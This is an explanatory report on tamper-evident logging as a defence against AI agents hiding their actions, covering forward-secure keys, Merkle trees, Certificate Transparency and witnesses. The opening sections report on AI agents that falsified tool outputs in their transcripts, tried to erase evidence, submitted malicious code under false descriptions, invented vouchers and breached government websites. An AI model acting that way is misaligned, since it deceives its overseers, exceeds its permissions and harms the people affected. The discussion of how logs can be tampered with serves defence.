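METR's team could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it relied on data that OpenAI supplied on request. On the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team got the larger set only on the third visit, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.

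The team had one good way to check for gaps, because the same events had left traces on the board and in the transcripts. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this it concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. But most of the transcripts were incomplete, so they contained only a little over 90% of what those agents had done there.

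Some of the gaps occurred when a container reset to an earlier state and erased the agent's recent history. Several agents hoped to cause such a loss on purpose. METR saw no sign that any succeeded during the period it studied, and thinks success unlikely given how often they failed. It also notes that a successful attempt could have erased its own evidence.

The cut-off date is a bigger limitation. On July 19, agents at OpenAI gained much wider control, including administrator rights over a cluster of machines in the company's research environment. METR had no transcripts from that episode. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, so METR could not rule out that agents had altered messages the day before. The finding that no agent edited earlier entries therefore applies only to the period when agents had less access.

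Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far too much for three people to read in six days. So the team gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. Roughly 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model.

The model's analysis was not very reliable. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. When one of those agents submitted malicious code under a false description, the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to check, suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the submission. METR did not catch the model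 lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

The falsifications found were all small and obvious, but those are the ones a reader would be most likely to notice, so subtler ones may have been missed. The AI examiners that Dai and colleagues tested missed some subtle alterations even in short runs, and nobody has measured how many they would miss in a transcript of several days' work.

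METR took no payment for the work, but it depends on good relations with AI companies. It writes that not wanting to discourage them from inviting outside investigators affected some of its decisions in drafting the report, though it stands by the conclusions.

### Incidents before and after

Before July, METR had been collecting cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 of them. In 25, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in its transcripts or other logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

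The catalogue is useful as a description of what agents did in the cases that people discovered. It is much less useful for estimating how often agents successfully erase evidence, because successful cases would be unlikely to reach the list. More than half the cases came from public documents, mostly published by the developers, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported worse ones. The agents that falsified tool calls in July went further than any in the catalogue in one respect, because they put false entries into their transcripts, but they still did not erase the record of what they had done.

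*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes 122 runs of a cyber test in which the institute had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off some of their developers' safeguards. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent using Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to vouch for the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

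The agent seems to have edited its posts on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, rather than the institute's transcripts. AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack the institute's systems, so the institute still had its record of the run and could see the agent change its story. The people on GitHub had no such record, and a project maintainer who arrived after the edit would have had to rely on what others remembered or had saved. In this case, a maintainer had already been suspicious enough to refuse the code.

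The institute's security team discovered the problem when it noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the test then looked at what the agent had been doing, and they had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. As at OpenAI, nobody discovered the problem by reading a transcript. AISI says it doesn't know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario, which makes it harder to infer from the edit how willing the model is to deceive.

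The hardest case to interpret became public in September. OpenAI's agents had entered Australian government websites without permission, including a data portal of the public health insurer Medicare in June. They did not reach individuals' medical records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the government learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened.

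Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, spent 48 hours investigating the agents at the security firm Asymmetric Security. Using only public data, they found activity by the agents against a long list of organisations between March and September. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, counts 55 sites. Much of the agents' work looked innocent at first, such as looking up health statistics, and most of the data they collected was public. But some of the methods the agents used to get around the limits of their sandbox erased records or made them inaccessible, so Majid and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had seen sensitive data.

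The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) reports that Asymmetric could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate, although the headline strongly implies that it was. The agents had opened private accounts on a web analytics service, which concealed their searches, and created temporary email inboxes, one of them set to delete itself after 48 hours. An agent might do this to destroy evidence, or merely because it needed an email address to sign up for something and took the quickest option.

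Agents were responsible for only some of the missing records. On June 21 an agent posted a request for Australian prescription data on a public wiki, and a site administrator later deleted the request. It is known only because another site kept a copy.

Investigators of the July incident could say what the tampering was for because they had the agents' reasoning. Majid and colleagues used public data, so they had only what the agents left on other people's websites.

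## Logs that destroy their old keys

Hugging Face could reconstruct the July attack partly because the agents left logs on a machine where they could have deleted or rewritten them. Forward-secure logging depends less on intruders leaving the logs alone. If an intruder takes over a machine at noon and finds every key on it, a verifier can still detect changes to that morning's logs.

An ordinary MAC doesn't protect old log entries from an intruder who takes over the machine, because the intruder also gets the key and can put valid tags on a rewritten version of last week's log. The logging system can prevent this by using each key briefly, computing the next key from it, and then erasing it.

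In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined this property, which they called forward integrity, and proposed MACs whose key changes each period. Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) described a complete logging scheme that changes the key after every entry. An earlier version appeared as *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*.

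### One key per entry

Suppose the machine and the verifier share a secret key k₁ when the log begins. To write entry n, with text mₙ, the machine computes

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, mₙ)

tₙ = MAC(kₙ, hₙ)

kₙ₊₁ = H(kₙ)

and then erases kₙ. The value hₙ continues the same kind of hash chain as in the three-entry example earlier, and tₙ is the entry's tag. The next key is a hash of the current one. Good hash functions are one-way, meaning that nobody can feasibly work out the input from the output, so someone who finds kₙ₊₁ cannot recover kₙ.

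The verifier has kept k₁, so it can compute any later key by hashing repeatedly. Because each hₙ depends on all the entries before it, a valid tag on the last entry authenticates the whole log up to that point.

Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with its own key, which the machine derives from the entry's MAC key and the type of event. The trusted machine that holds k₁ can give an auditor the encryption keys for only some types of entry. The auditor can read those entries but can't forge them, because an encryption key doesn't reveal the MAC key it was derived from.

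### A break-in after entry 100

Suppose an intruder gains full control just after the machine writes entry 100, and entries 97 to 100 record the break-in. The disk holds all 100 entries with their hashes and tags. Memory holds k₁₀₁, but the machine has erased k₁ to k₁₀₀.

The intruder wants entry 97 to show a routine login. Changing its text changes h₉₇, and therefore h₉₈, h₉₉ and h₁₀₀. Recomputing these hashes is easy, but the new tags require the keys k₉₇ to k₁₀₀. The intruder would have to reverse H to get even the most recent of these keys. The verifier hashes k₁ 96 times to get k₉₇, computes the tag that entry 97 should have, and finds that it doesn't match the one in the log.

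The intruder can write anything in entry 101, though. It could log that a maintenance test caused the alarm in entry 97, and the tag on entry 101 would be valid.

| What the intruder tries | What it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite entry 97 | Four erased keys | The verifier detects the change |
| Remove entry 98 and renumber the two after it | Two erased keys | The verifier detects the change |
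| Write a false entry 101 | k₁₀₁, which it has | The entry passes verification |
| Cut the log off after entry 96 | No key | The rest passes, unless the verifier knows the log was longer |
| Delete the whole log | No key | The evidence is gone, but the verifier notices if it knows the log existed |

If the intruder cuts off the end of the log, it can't resume the log after entry 96, because the next entry would need k₉₇. It therefore has to choose between a log that contains the break-in and one that stops just before it. On a machine that normally logs something every few seconds, a log that stops is suspicious.

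Schneier and Kelsey add two precautions against missing entries. The logging machine sends its starting key to the trusted machine when it opens a log, so the trusted machine has a record that the log should exist. When the logging machine closes a log normally, it writes a final entry and erases the last key. An intruder who arrives later can't shorten the log and add a new final entry, because the logging machine no longer has the key for that position.

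Zhao and colleagues, who built the logging system Nitro, define the guarantee as a game. The attacker chooses the text of the entries, then receives the keys and tags that an intruder would find on the machine. The attacker wins by producing an altered or shortened log that still passes verification. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. The simple scheme above does not meet this definition, because an attacker could cut off the end of the log without failing verification.

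### Where the protection stops

Forward security does not protect entries written after the compromise. Schneier and Kelsey regard this as unavoidable, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. Kelsey also wrote, in an email quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

It may also be unclear which entries those are. If the log in the example grows to 500 entries, all 500 have valid tags, and the verifier can't tell from the tags that the last 400 are worthless as evidence. The verifier has to date the break-in from the content of the earlier entries or from some other source.

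Cryptography also can't stop anyone from deleting a log. Preventing deletion requires hardware that can't erase what it has written, such as a write-once disk or a printer. Schneier and Kelsey mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

The usual defence against cutting off the end of a log is a checkpoint held elsewhere. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines could hold checkpoints for one another by exchanging their latest hashes and logging the ones they receive. An intruder on one machine would then have to account for hashes stored on machines it doesn't control. They say designers can adjust how often a machine contacts the trusted machine, with more frequent contact for machines that are more likely to be compromised.

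Forward security also depends on the machine erasing its old keys. If a backup made after entry 50 contains k₅₁, anyone with that backup can compute k₅₂ to k₁₀₀ and rewrite the log from entry 51 onwards. The verifier's copy of k₁ is even more sensitive because every other key can be computed from it. An AI that controls a whole organisation might be able to reach both the backups and the verifier, in which case forward security would not protect the log even if the logging machine had erased its own keys.

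One way to reduce the risk from the verifier's copy is to keep it offline. *SealFSv2* (Guardiola-Múzquiz and Soriano-Salvador, 2022) stores a long sequence of random-looking data on two disks. The logging machine uses successive pieces from one disk as keys and overwrites each after use. Someone disconnects the other disk at the start and keeps it in a safe place until an audit, so an intruder who controls every networked machine still can't read it. Keys from the disk don't depend on one another, whereas keys computed by repeated hashing become theoretically weaker as the chain gets longer. To save space, the system can also compute several keys from each piece. In the paper's tests on ordinary hardware, using stored keys or a mixture of both methods was faster than computing every key from the previous one.

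Events logged just before a compromise are also vulnerable. Many logging systems queue events and process them a little later, so the events that reveal the break-in may still be in the queue when the intruder gains control. Zhao and colleagues assume that the machine has time to tag those events quickly before the intruder gains administrator rights, but not to pass them to a separate program first. Even in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, an intruder who takes over after the machine tags an entry but before it replaces the key can forge that entry.

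### Sealing in practice

Many Linux machines keep their logs in the journal of systemd, a program that starts and manages the system's other services. The journal has an optional feature called Forward Secure Sealing, which by default changes the sealing key every 15 minutes. The administrator stores a separate verification key on another device. An intruder may therefore be able to alter entries from the current interval without detection. If an AI agent went from first access to full control within one interval, those entries could cover the entire break-in.

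Felix Dörre and Astrid Ottenhues published a security analysis of this feature in 2023. They found several vulnerabilities, one of which would let an attacker forge past entries without the verification tool detecting it. The cause was a mismatch between what the cryptographic component guaranteed and how the rest of the journal used it. If the surrounding software has such a flaw, an intruder can get around forward security without reversing a hash.

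Another practical obstacle is processing time. A busy server generates a huge number of events, and tagging each one immediately can slow down everything else. Zhao and colleagues measured an earlier tamper-evident system, QuickLog2, and found that its logging used between 16% and 895% as much processor time as the programs it logged.

Nitro tags events inside the operating system's kernel and gives each processor core its own key so that cores don't have to wait for one another. Administrators can install it without rebuilding the kernel. According to its designers, Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems under heavy load and 2 to 10 times better in more realistic tests. A variant called Nitro-R reduced the overhead by another 34% on average by filtering out events it classified as redundant.

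The results on lost data matter more for completeness. Under conditions in which Nitro lost almost nothing, the other systems lost between 31% and 98% of the log data. At 98%, a log of 1,000 events would contain only 20. If the system drops the other 980 before tagging them, the remaining 20 still pass verification, and a verifier who checks only the tags would not detect the loss. This can happen without an attack, and an investigator might later find it hard to distinguish the loss from a cover-up.

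Nitro also differs from the simple scheme in how it handles a log whose end has been cut off. It keeps one running tag, which it recomputes for each new entry from the previous tag, the entry and the current key. To pass off the first 96 entries as the whole log, an intruder would need the tag as it stood after entry 96, but Nitro has already overwritten it. Because Nitro destroys old tags as well as old keys, a shortened log can be detected without an outside checkpoint.

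With a single running tag, as in QuickLog2, one altered entry makes the whole log fail verification, and the verifier can't tell which entry it was. KennyLoggings, another earlier system, stores a tag for every entry, so the verifier can find the altered one. But an intruder can then more easily cut off the end of the log unnoticed, because the old tags are still on the disk. Nitro occasionally stores its running tag in encrypted form. These stored tags narrow down where a change occurred, and an intruder can't use them to shorten the log.

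### Verifying without being able to forge

As with any MAC, whoever can check these logs can also forge them. That may be acceptable if a company is checking its own servers, but the logs are less useful for convincing shareholders or a court, who would have to trust whoever holds k₁.

Digital signatures let people verify a log without having the key needed to write one. The machine signs each entry with a private key, then replaces that key and erases the old one. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) extended Schneier and Kelsey's approach in this way, and Kelsey thought this made such logs far more practical.

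Signatures are much slower to compute and check than MACs. *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-Only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) presents LogFAS, a scheme designed to reduce this work. In the comparable public-key schemes the paper reviews, the number of slow operations needed to verify a log grows with its length. LogFAS needs the same small number whether the log has ten entries or a million, plus a fast hash for each entry. A central office creates all the keys before the machines go into use, and each verifier needs only two public keys, however many machines there are. LogFAS also signs a counter so that nobody can shorten the log unnoticed.

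Yavuz and colleagues gave a proof that LogFAS was secure, but it was wrong. Hartung's 2019 thesis, *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data*, presents four attacks on LogFAS and two other published schemes. The attacks allow almost arbitrary forgeries, in some cases by recovering the secret key. Three of them contradict security properties that the schemes' designers claimed to have proved, and Hartung identifies the errors in those proofs.

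This qualifies the earlier point that skill doesn't help an intruder recompute a log's checks unless it can break the cryptography. The weakness in these schemes was in their specialised design, and an AI that is good at mathematics might find similar errors in other schemes before the people relying on them do. This is a reason to prefer a simple design built from standard parts, even if a more elaborate one is faster or more convenient to verify.

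Hartung also designed a way to publish excerpts from a log so that anyone can check that no relevant entry was left out. A company could use it to show a court every entry about one customer without revealing the others. The check covers only what was logged, so an excerpt can pass even if the machine never recorded a relevant event.

### How AI agents' logs compare

AI agents' logs mostly lack even the older protections. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks (software for building and running agents) and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only an append-only log written by the framework itself, in one case with a checksum. A language model read the code and had to quote the relevant parts for each verdict. A model from a different company agreed on 15 of the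 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the other.

Pirch and colleagues found that most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on could overwrite. Of the four agents they attacked, only NemoClaw protected its logs even partially, and the researchers could still tamper with them. The only log they failed to alter was Nanobot's, which had no such protection. An agent's resistance to one attack therefore doesn't reliably show how well it protects its log in general.

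Logging is part of a wider problem with accountability. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. It concludes that few documented deployments can reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards.

Several 2026 proposals would add hash chains to agents' logs. *aiAuthZ* moves the decision about each tool call to a separate machine, so the agent's own software holds neither the keys nor the rules. Because permanent logs can conflict with privacy, its chain covers hashes of the sensitive contents. An operator can then erase the contents after a set time, and the chain still passes verification.

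*Agent Flight Recorder* publishes a hash summarising each batch of events on a public blockchain, which serves as the outside checkpoint. The system added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, or about 5 seconds and 51 megabytes for 100,000 events. Publishing a hash for every 100 of those events cost $2.30 in total. In tests on artificial workloads, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split view, with no false alarms.

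At that price, an agent's operator can hardly reject checkpoints as too expensive. But an intruder may be able to rewrite anything the agent has logged since the last published hash, up to 99 events. Changing the key with every entry would help in that interval, because each entry is protected once the machine has tagged it and erased the key. A checkpoint is useful only once it has left the machine, whereas changing keys works offline but depends on securely erasing each old key.

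An outside checkpoint also helps only if the operator uses it. *BioFirewall* can verify its log against a checkpoint held elsewhere and includes a way to publish one, but its developers don't run a service to store checkpoints, so each operator has to arrange storage.

*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) is about missing log entries. Agents often run behind a component that approves or refuses each tool call and logs the decision. That component depends on a database, a network and other services, so records are most likely to go missing when the system is under stress. Several published designs write the log entry after the decision or let the agent continue if logging fails. A system can instead fail closed, refusing any call it can't record. This makes the log more complete, but a fault in the logging system can stop the agent.

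Failing closed covers only the calls that reach the component. If an agent finds another way to act, the component makes no decision and has nothing to log.

### Checking against a record the agent does not write

Zhao argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a log's completeness must be tested against a record that the agent doesn't write. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent to outsiders in March. A single email with no recorded approval contradicts the claim if the record of approvals is complete. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that no emails are missing from the log.

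A mail gateway run by a different team could show whether the agent left an email out of its log, as long as every email has to pass through the gateway and the agent can't alter the gateway's record. Hashes, signatures and outside checkpoints can't show this, because an email the agent never logged leaves all of them unchanged.

Regulation may not ensure that such a record exists. The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Zhao's proposed method for checking claims is untested.

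Dai and colleagues tested a second record, the ledger their sandbox kept of each agent's run, including against an AI adversary. They gave a model the comparison rules and the ledger and asked it to add false material that the comparison would miss. It made 100 attempts over two rounds. The original check missed 35 of them, all because of the same gap in the rules. The researchers closed the gap with a one-line change after the first round, and the revised check caught all 50 attempts in the second. The model could not write to the ledger, so this tested only the rules, not whether an AI could forge both records.

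They also tested a case resembling the false command outputs in OpenAI's July transcripts. A program sent both the agent and its transcript a false result showing that a failed software test had passed. The ledger's copy of the messages between agent and model contained the same false result, because the model had received it. But the ledger also recorded whether each program had finished successfully, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs with a failed test to conceal. Forward security would not have exposed it, because the result was already false when it entered the transcript.

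## The DigiNotar break-in and public certificate logs

In July 2011 an intruder controlled every server that DigiNotar, a Dutch company, used to issue website certificates. The intruder tampered with the company's databases and logs. This came close to a full-system compromise. The security firm Fox-IT published a detailed account of what it could and could not reconstruct.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements, and a browser accepts a certificate from any authority on its list. DigiNotar was on the major browsers' lists in 2011, so anyone who could make its servers sign a certificate for google.com and could redirect people's traffic could pose as Google.

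### What happened to the logs

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), Fox-IT's final report, dates the first break-in to June 17, 2011. The intruder reached the part of the network with the certificate servers on July 1, issued the first false certificate on July 10, and took over all eight servers. The interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), explains that the servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single weak administrator password gave access to all of them.

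DigiNotar's servers kept their logs on their own disks, with no separate log server. Fox-IT therefore treated suspicious entries as inconclusive, and did not take their absence as evidence that nothing had happened. On one server, which issued certificates for the Dutch government, logging stopped for about eight hours on the night the intruder arrived. On another, it stopped for six and a half hours, shortly after a burst of false certificates.

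The issuing software signed blocks of its log, and a DigiNotar employee used the same software to check the signatures. Only two log files failed the check, both from one server, and the log with the eight-hour gap passed. At least one of the two probably failed because staff shut the server down when they saw it issuing false certificates.

### Why nobody knows how many certificates were false

Fox-IT found 531 false certificates in the logs but only 332 of them in the databases, which showed that someone had deleted database records. The intruder controlled both the logs and the databases but had not made them agree.

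Database files, including deleted ones that Fox-IT recovered, also contained 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate or log entry. Software errors or abandoned requests could have produced some of them. But people's browsers had tried to check several of these numbers, and Fox-IT thought it plausible that most or all of the 236 came from false certificates.

Some of the 236 unexplained serial numbers may belong to certificates already counted among the 531. One server accounted for 203 of them, and its log had 198 false certificates whose serial numbers were unknown. These could largely be the same certificates, but nobody could tell because the log recorded each certificate's name without its serial number. The other 33 numbers are more worrying, since they came from three servers whose logs showed no false certificates.

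The count of 531 also depended on which names the intruder chose. Investigators recognised the false certificates because they were for sites such as www.cia.gov and www.facebook.com, whose owners were not DigiNotar customers. They might have missed one issued for an ordinary Dutch customer. In September 2011 Prins gave the total as 531 and saw no indication of more, though he acknowledged that others might exist. The final report, eleven months later, called the total "unverifiable".

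Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that even certificates dated before the break-in could no longer be trusted, because the intruder might have made near-copies of them. They made an exception for one authority, which issued certificates for card payments in shops. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a separate hardware device, and each key had to be activated with a smartcard. DigiNotar said that this authority's smartcard had been in a vault throughout, but it had no record of when the other cards were in use. Some of the other keys were evidently always active. For the rest, a handwritten list of when each card was used might have ruled out forgery, which the thousands of log entries could not do.

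### The evidence outside DigiNotar's servers

A routine test at DigiNotar compared its certificates with its back-office records. The test had been out of order, and when staff repaired it on July 19, it found certificates with no matching records. DigiNotar revoked these, found more over the next eight days, and believed by the end of July that it had dealt with the problem.

DigiNotar had missed a certificate covering all of Google's addresses. On August 28 a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning he had seen in Google Chrome. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's sites, and this one failed. DigiNotar's staff searched their management software for the certificate's serial number and didn't find it. The only trace of it on the servers was in a deleted file.

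When a browser receives a certificate, it may check with the issuing authority whether the certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's logs of these requests were also evidence. Requests about the false Google certificate came from 298,140 internet addresses, and 95% of the requests came from Iran. The first three requests came from an address that Fox-IT also connected with the break-in.

DigiNotar's system had returned a status of "good" for the certificate to all these browsers, because the standard at the time required that response for any serial number the authority had no record of. On September 1, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar began treating every certificate missing from its back-office records as revoked. This let it revoke the false certificates without a complete list of them, as long as its list of genuine ones was reliable. The company was bankrupt by September 20.

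### A hash in the Sunday paper

DigiNotar's servers had been the only place where anyone could look up which certificates DigiNotar had signed. The remedy was to publish that record in a form that even its keeper could not change without being detected. Most of the ideas needed to do this were already twenty years old.

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted to prove when a document existed, even if the company that stamped it was dishonest. This is a stricter requirement than that of forward-secure keys, which rely on the machine having recorded the entries truthfully.

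In their scheme, a client sends the company a hash of the document, which keeps the contents private. The company returns a signed certificate with a sequence number, the time, the client's hash and a link to the previous certificate. After serving the next client, the company tells the first client who that was. Anyone who doubts a time-stamp can ask the next client for their certificate, which should contain the disputed hash, and then ask the client after that.

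The company can't backdate a document, because it would have to insert the document's hash into certificates that other people already hold. It can't stamp a document with a future date either, because it doesn't yet know which requests will come just before that date. Haber and Stornetta thought the company could cheat only by inventing a chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

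They also proposed a version with no company. The document's hash determines which k users must sign and date it, in a way the author can't predict or control. If a fraction ε of users would sign a false date, a cheat has to try about (1/ε)ᵏ hashes before one selects only dishonest users. If half the users are dishonest and 40 must sign, that is about a trillion attempts. If 90% are dishonest, the system needs a little over 260 signatures for the same protection.

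A forged chain of hashes fails if honest people hold even one hash from the real chain. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) suggested combining many documents' hashes into a single hash each day and printing it in a newspaper. Libraries would keep the newspaper on microfilm, so a forger would have to alter copies in many places. May (1994) quotes the inventors as saying they had printed their hashes in the Sunday *New York Times* for over two years.

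Bayer and colleagues also considered what happens if someone breaks the hash function. They proposed stamping the document and its old certificate together with a better function before the old one fails. The 1991 paper had suggested stamping only the certificate, but they pointed out that this doesn't work, because once the old function was broken, a forger could attach the certificate to a different document with the same old hash.

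### How a tree of hashes works

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines many hashes into one. If a log has eight entries with hashes a to h, its operator hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, is left.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h |
| Pairs | ab, cd, ef, gh |
| Fours | abcd, efgh |
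| Root | abcdefgh |

Here ab stands for H(a, b), abcd for H(ab, cd), and so on. The root serves as a checkpoint because changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose a verifier has the third of eight entries and the root. The operator supplies the three hashes d, ab and efgh. The verifier hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd to get abcd, and combines abcd with efgh. If the result matches the root, the entry is in the log at that position. With a simple hash chain, the verifier would need six items, the chain's hash after the second entry and the five later entries.

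Each proof needs about log₂ N hashes for a tree with N entries, which is about 20 hashes for a million entries and 30 for a billion.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the verifier saved a checkpoint when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The old root was H(abcd, ef). The operator supplies abcd, ef and gh. The verifier combines abcd with ef, which must give the old root. Then it combines ef with gh, and abcd with the result, which must give the new root. If the operator has changed entry 2 since the checkpoint, no value of abcd will pass both tests.

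Crosby and Wallach built a logging system on this principle, called a history tree. Earlier designs could show efficiently that one version of a log contained an entry, but to confirm that two versions agreed, auditors had to read every entry added between them. In a log of 80 million events, the history tree proved an event's presence with 3 kilobytes of data, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. An auditor can also skip entries without leaving them unprotected, because changing an entry would change the hashes above it.

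Crosby and Wallach never trust the machine that keeps the log. Their design is therefore suitable when an AI agent has had administrator rights since installation, whereas forward security is not. But it requires at least one incorruptible auditor, and clients must pass on each new checkpoint immediately, before anyone could persuade them to help hide something.

### Making every certificate public

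Work on a public record of certificates began in 2011 in response to the DigiNotar break-in, according to the encyclopedia article *Certificate Transparency*. A team led by Google introduced the system two years later. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) explains how it works from the viewpoint of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that also runs logs.

A certificate authority submits each new certificate to several public logs, which are Merkle trees. Each log's operator returns a signed receipt, and the authority includes the receipts in the finished certificate. Browsers generally reject certificates without these receipts. Website owners can search the logs for certificates issued in their name, or pay someone to do it.

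With public certificate logs, the intruder at DigiNotar could still have signed a certificate for Google. But browsers would have rejected it unless it was in the logs, where Google could have seen it. The actual certificate existed for seven weeks before a user noticed it.

This also answers the problem of completeness, which hashes alone can't solve. An authority can still leave a certificate out of the logs, but the certificate is then of little use, because the system treats anything without a record as false, as DigiNotar's emergency rule of September 2011 did.

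For years, authorities were exempt from the obligation when they issued certificates for uses outside browsers. DigiCert, another large authority, says some customers asked for unlogged certificates to keep their domain names private. All public certificates of this kind must now be logged, and DigiCert began logging all its new ones on June 1, 2026.

The logs have exposed misconduct by authorities as well as break-ins. The timeline published by Transparency.dev, a community site for people who build such logs, includes WoSign, an authority that backdated certificates.

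### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest operator can still keep two versions of a log, which is called a split view. For example, the operator could show people in Iran a version with a false Google certificate and show everyone else, including Google, a version without it. Each version has a valid root and passes every inclusion and consistency proof, so checks within one version can't reveal the split.

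In 2016 Izenpe, a Spanish certificate authority that also ran a log, accidentally signed two different histories with the same key. It had used the log's real signing key for a test version, and it lost its status as a log operator as a result.

People who have seen different versions of the log can detect a split view by comparing checkpoints. If the operator has signed two different roots for the same number of entries, the signatures prove that something is wrong. Crosby and Wallach suggest that clients and auditors share checkpoints with each other, which they call gossip, or that the operator publish each checkpoint where everyone will see the same one. The newspaper was an early example of publishing checkpoints this way.

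Gossip works only if people compare the checkpoints they receive. Most people never look at one, and the victim of a targeted attack may have no contact with anyone who saw the other version. Browsers can do some of the checking. Ristić (2022) reports in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* that Chrome began auditing receipts in March 2021. A year later it dropped its rule that every certificate must be in at least one log run by Google.

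Requiring receipts from several logs also helps, because an attacker would then need the cooperation of a certificate authority and at least two logs to use a false certificate without exposing it.

### Witnesses

Witnesses routinely compare checkpoints so readers don't have to. A witness stores the latest checkpoint it has seen from a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof and countersigns only if the proof is valid. Readers accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it.

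How many witnesses must be honest depends on how many signatures readers require. Suppose readers require signatures from k of N witnesses. To create a split view, the operator needs k signatures on each of two conflicting checkpoints. An honest witness signs only one of the two, so at least 2k − N witnesses must be dishonest and sign both. Requiring more signatures makes a split view harder, but fewer witnesses can then be offline before the log has to stop. With 15 witnesses, the numbers are as follows.

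| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 |

Requiring signatures from a bare majority of the 15 witnesses gives weak protection against a split view. The operator can show one version of the log to seven honest witnesses and another to the other seven, and a single dishonest witness can then sign both, giving each version the required eight signatures. If readers require all 15 signatures, one honest witness is enough to prevent a split view, but any single witness can stop the log by going offline.

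An intruder who takes over enough witnesses can show readers a false view of the log that carries all the required signatures. The intruder still can't change the checkpoints people saved earlier, and if a witness signs two conflicting checkpoints, anyone who later sees both has proof that it did. That proof may come too late for someone who has already relied on the false checkpoint.

The table also assumes that witnesses fail independently. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes the ArmoredWitness, a small device that custodians around the world install and run. Fifteen were in use, spread out to make it harder to coerce the team behind them. But all 15 run the same software on the same hardware, so a software flaw could affect every device at once. One team at Google, TrustFabric, is also responsible for the whole network. The team has published the hardware and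 software designs and publicly logs each software update, so outsiders can check what the devices run. The article says the system would be stronger with more independent organisations.

Fifteen devices that depend on one team might provide little more protection than one device if that team faces a court order or a threat. Counting organisations, countries and separately written programs would be safer than counting signatures.

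### Logs and witnesses in 2025 and 2026

McPherrin counted over a dozen log services in 2025, most run by certificate authorities. In *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, Acer (2025) thanks eight organisations, including Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert and Let's Encrypt. Chrome's monitor checks the logs almost continuously for availability, missing certificates and inconsistent trees. Chrome's engineers aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours.

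Browser makers decide which logs to recognise, and that power is quite concentrated. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, recognises the logs listed by Chromium, the project behind Chrome, though it may disqualify a log independently (Wilson, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*).

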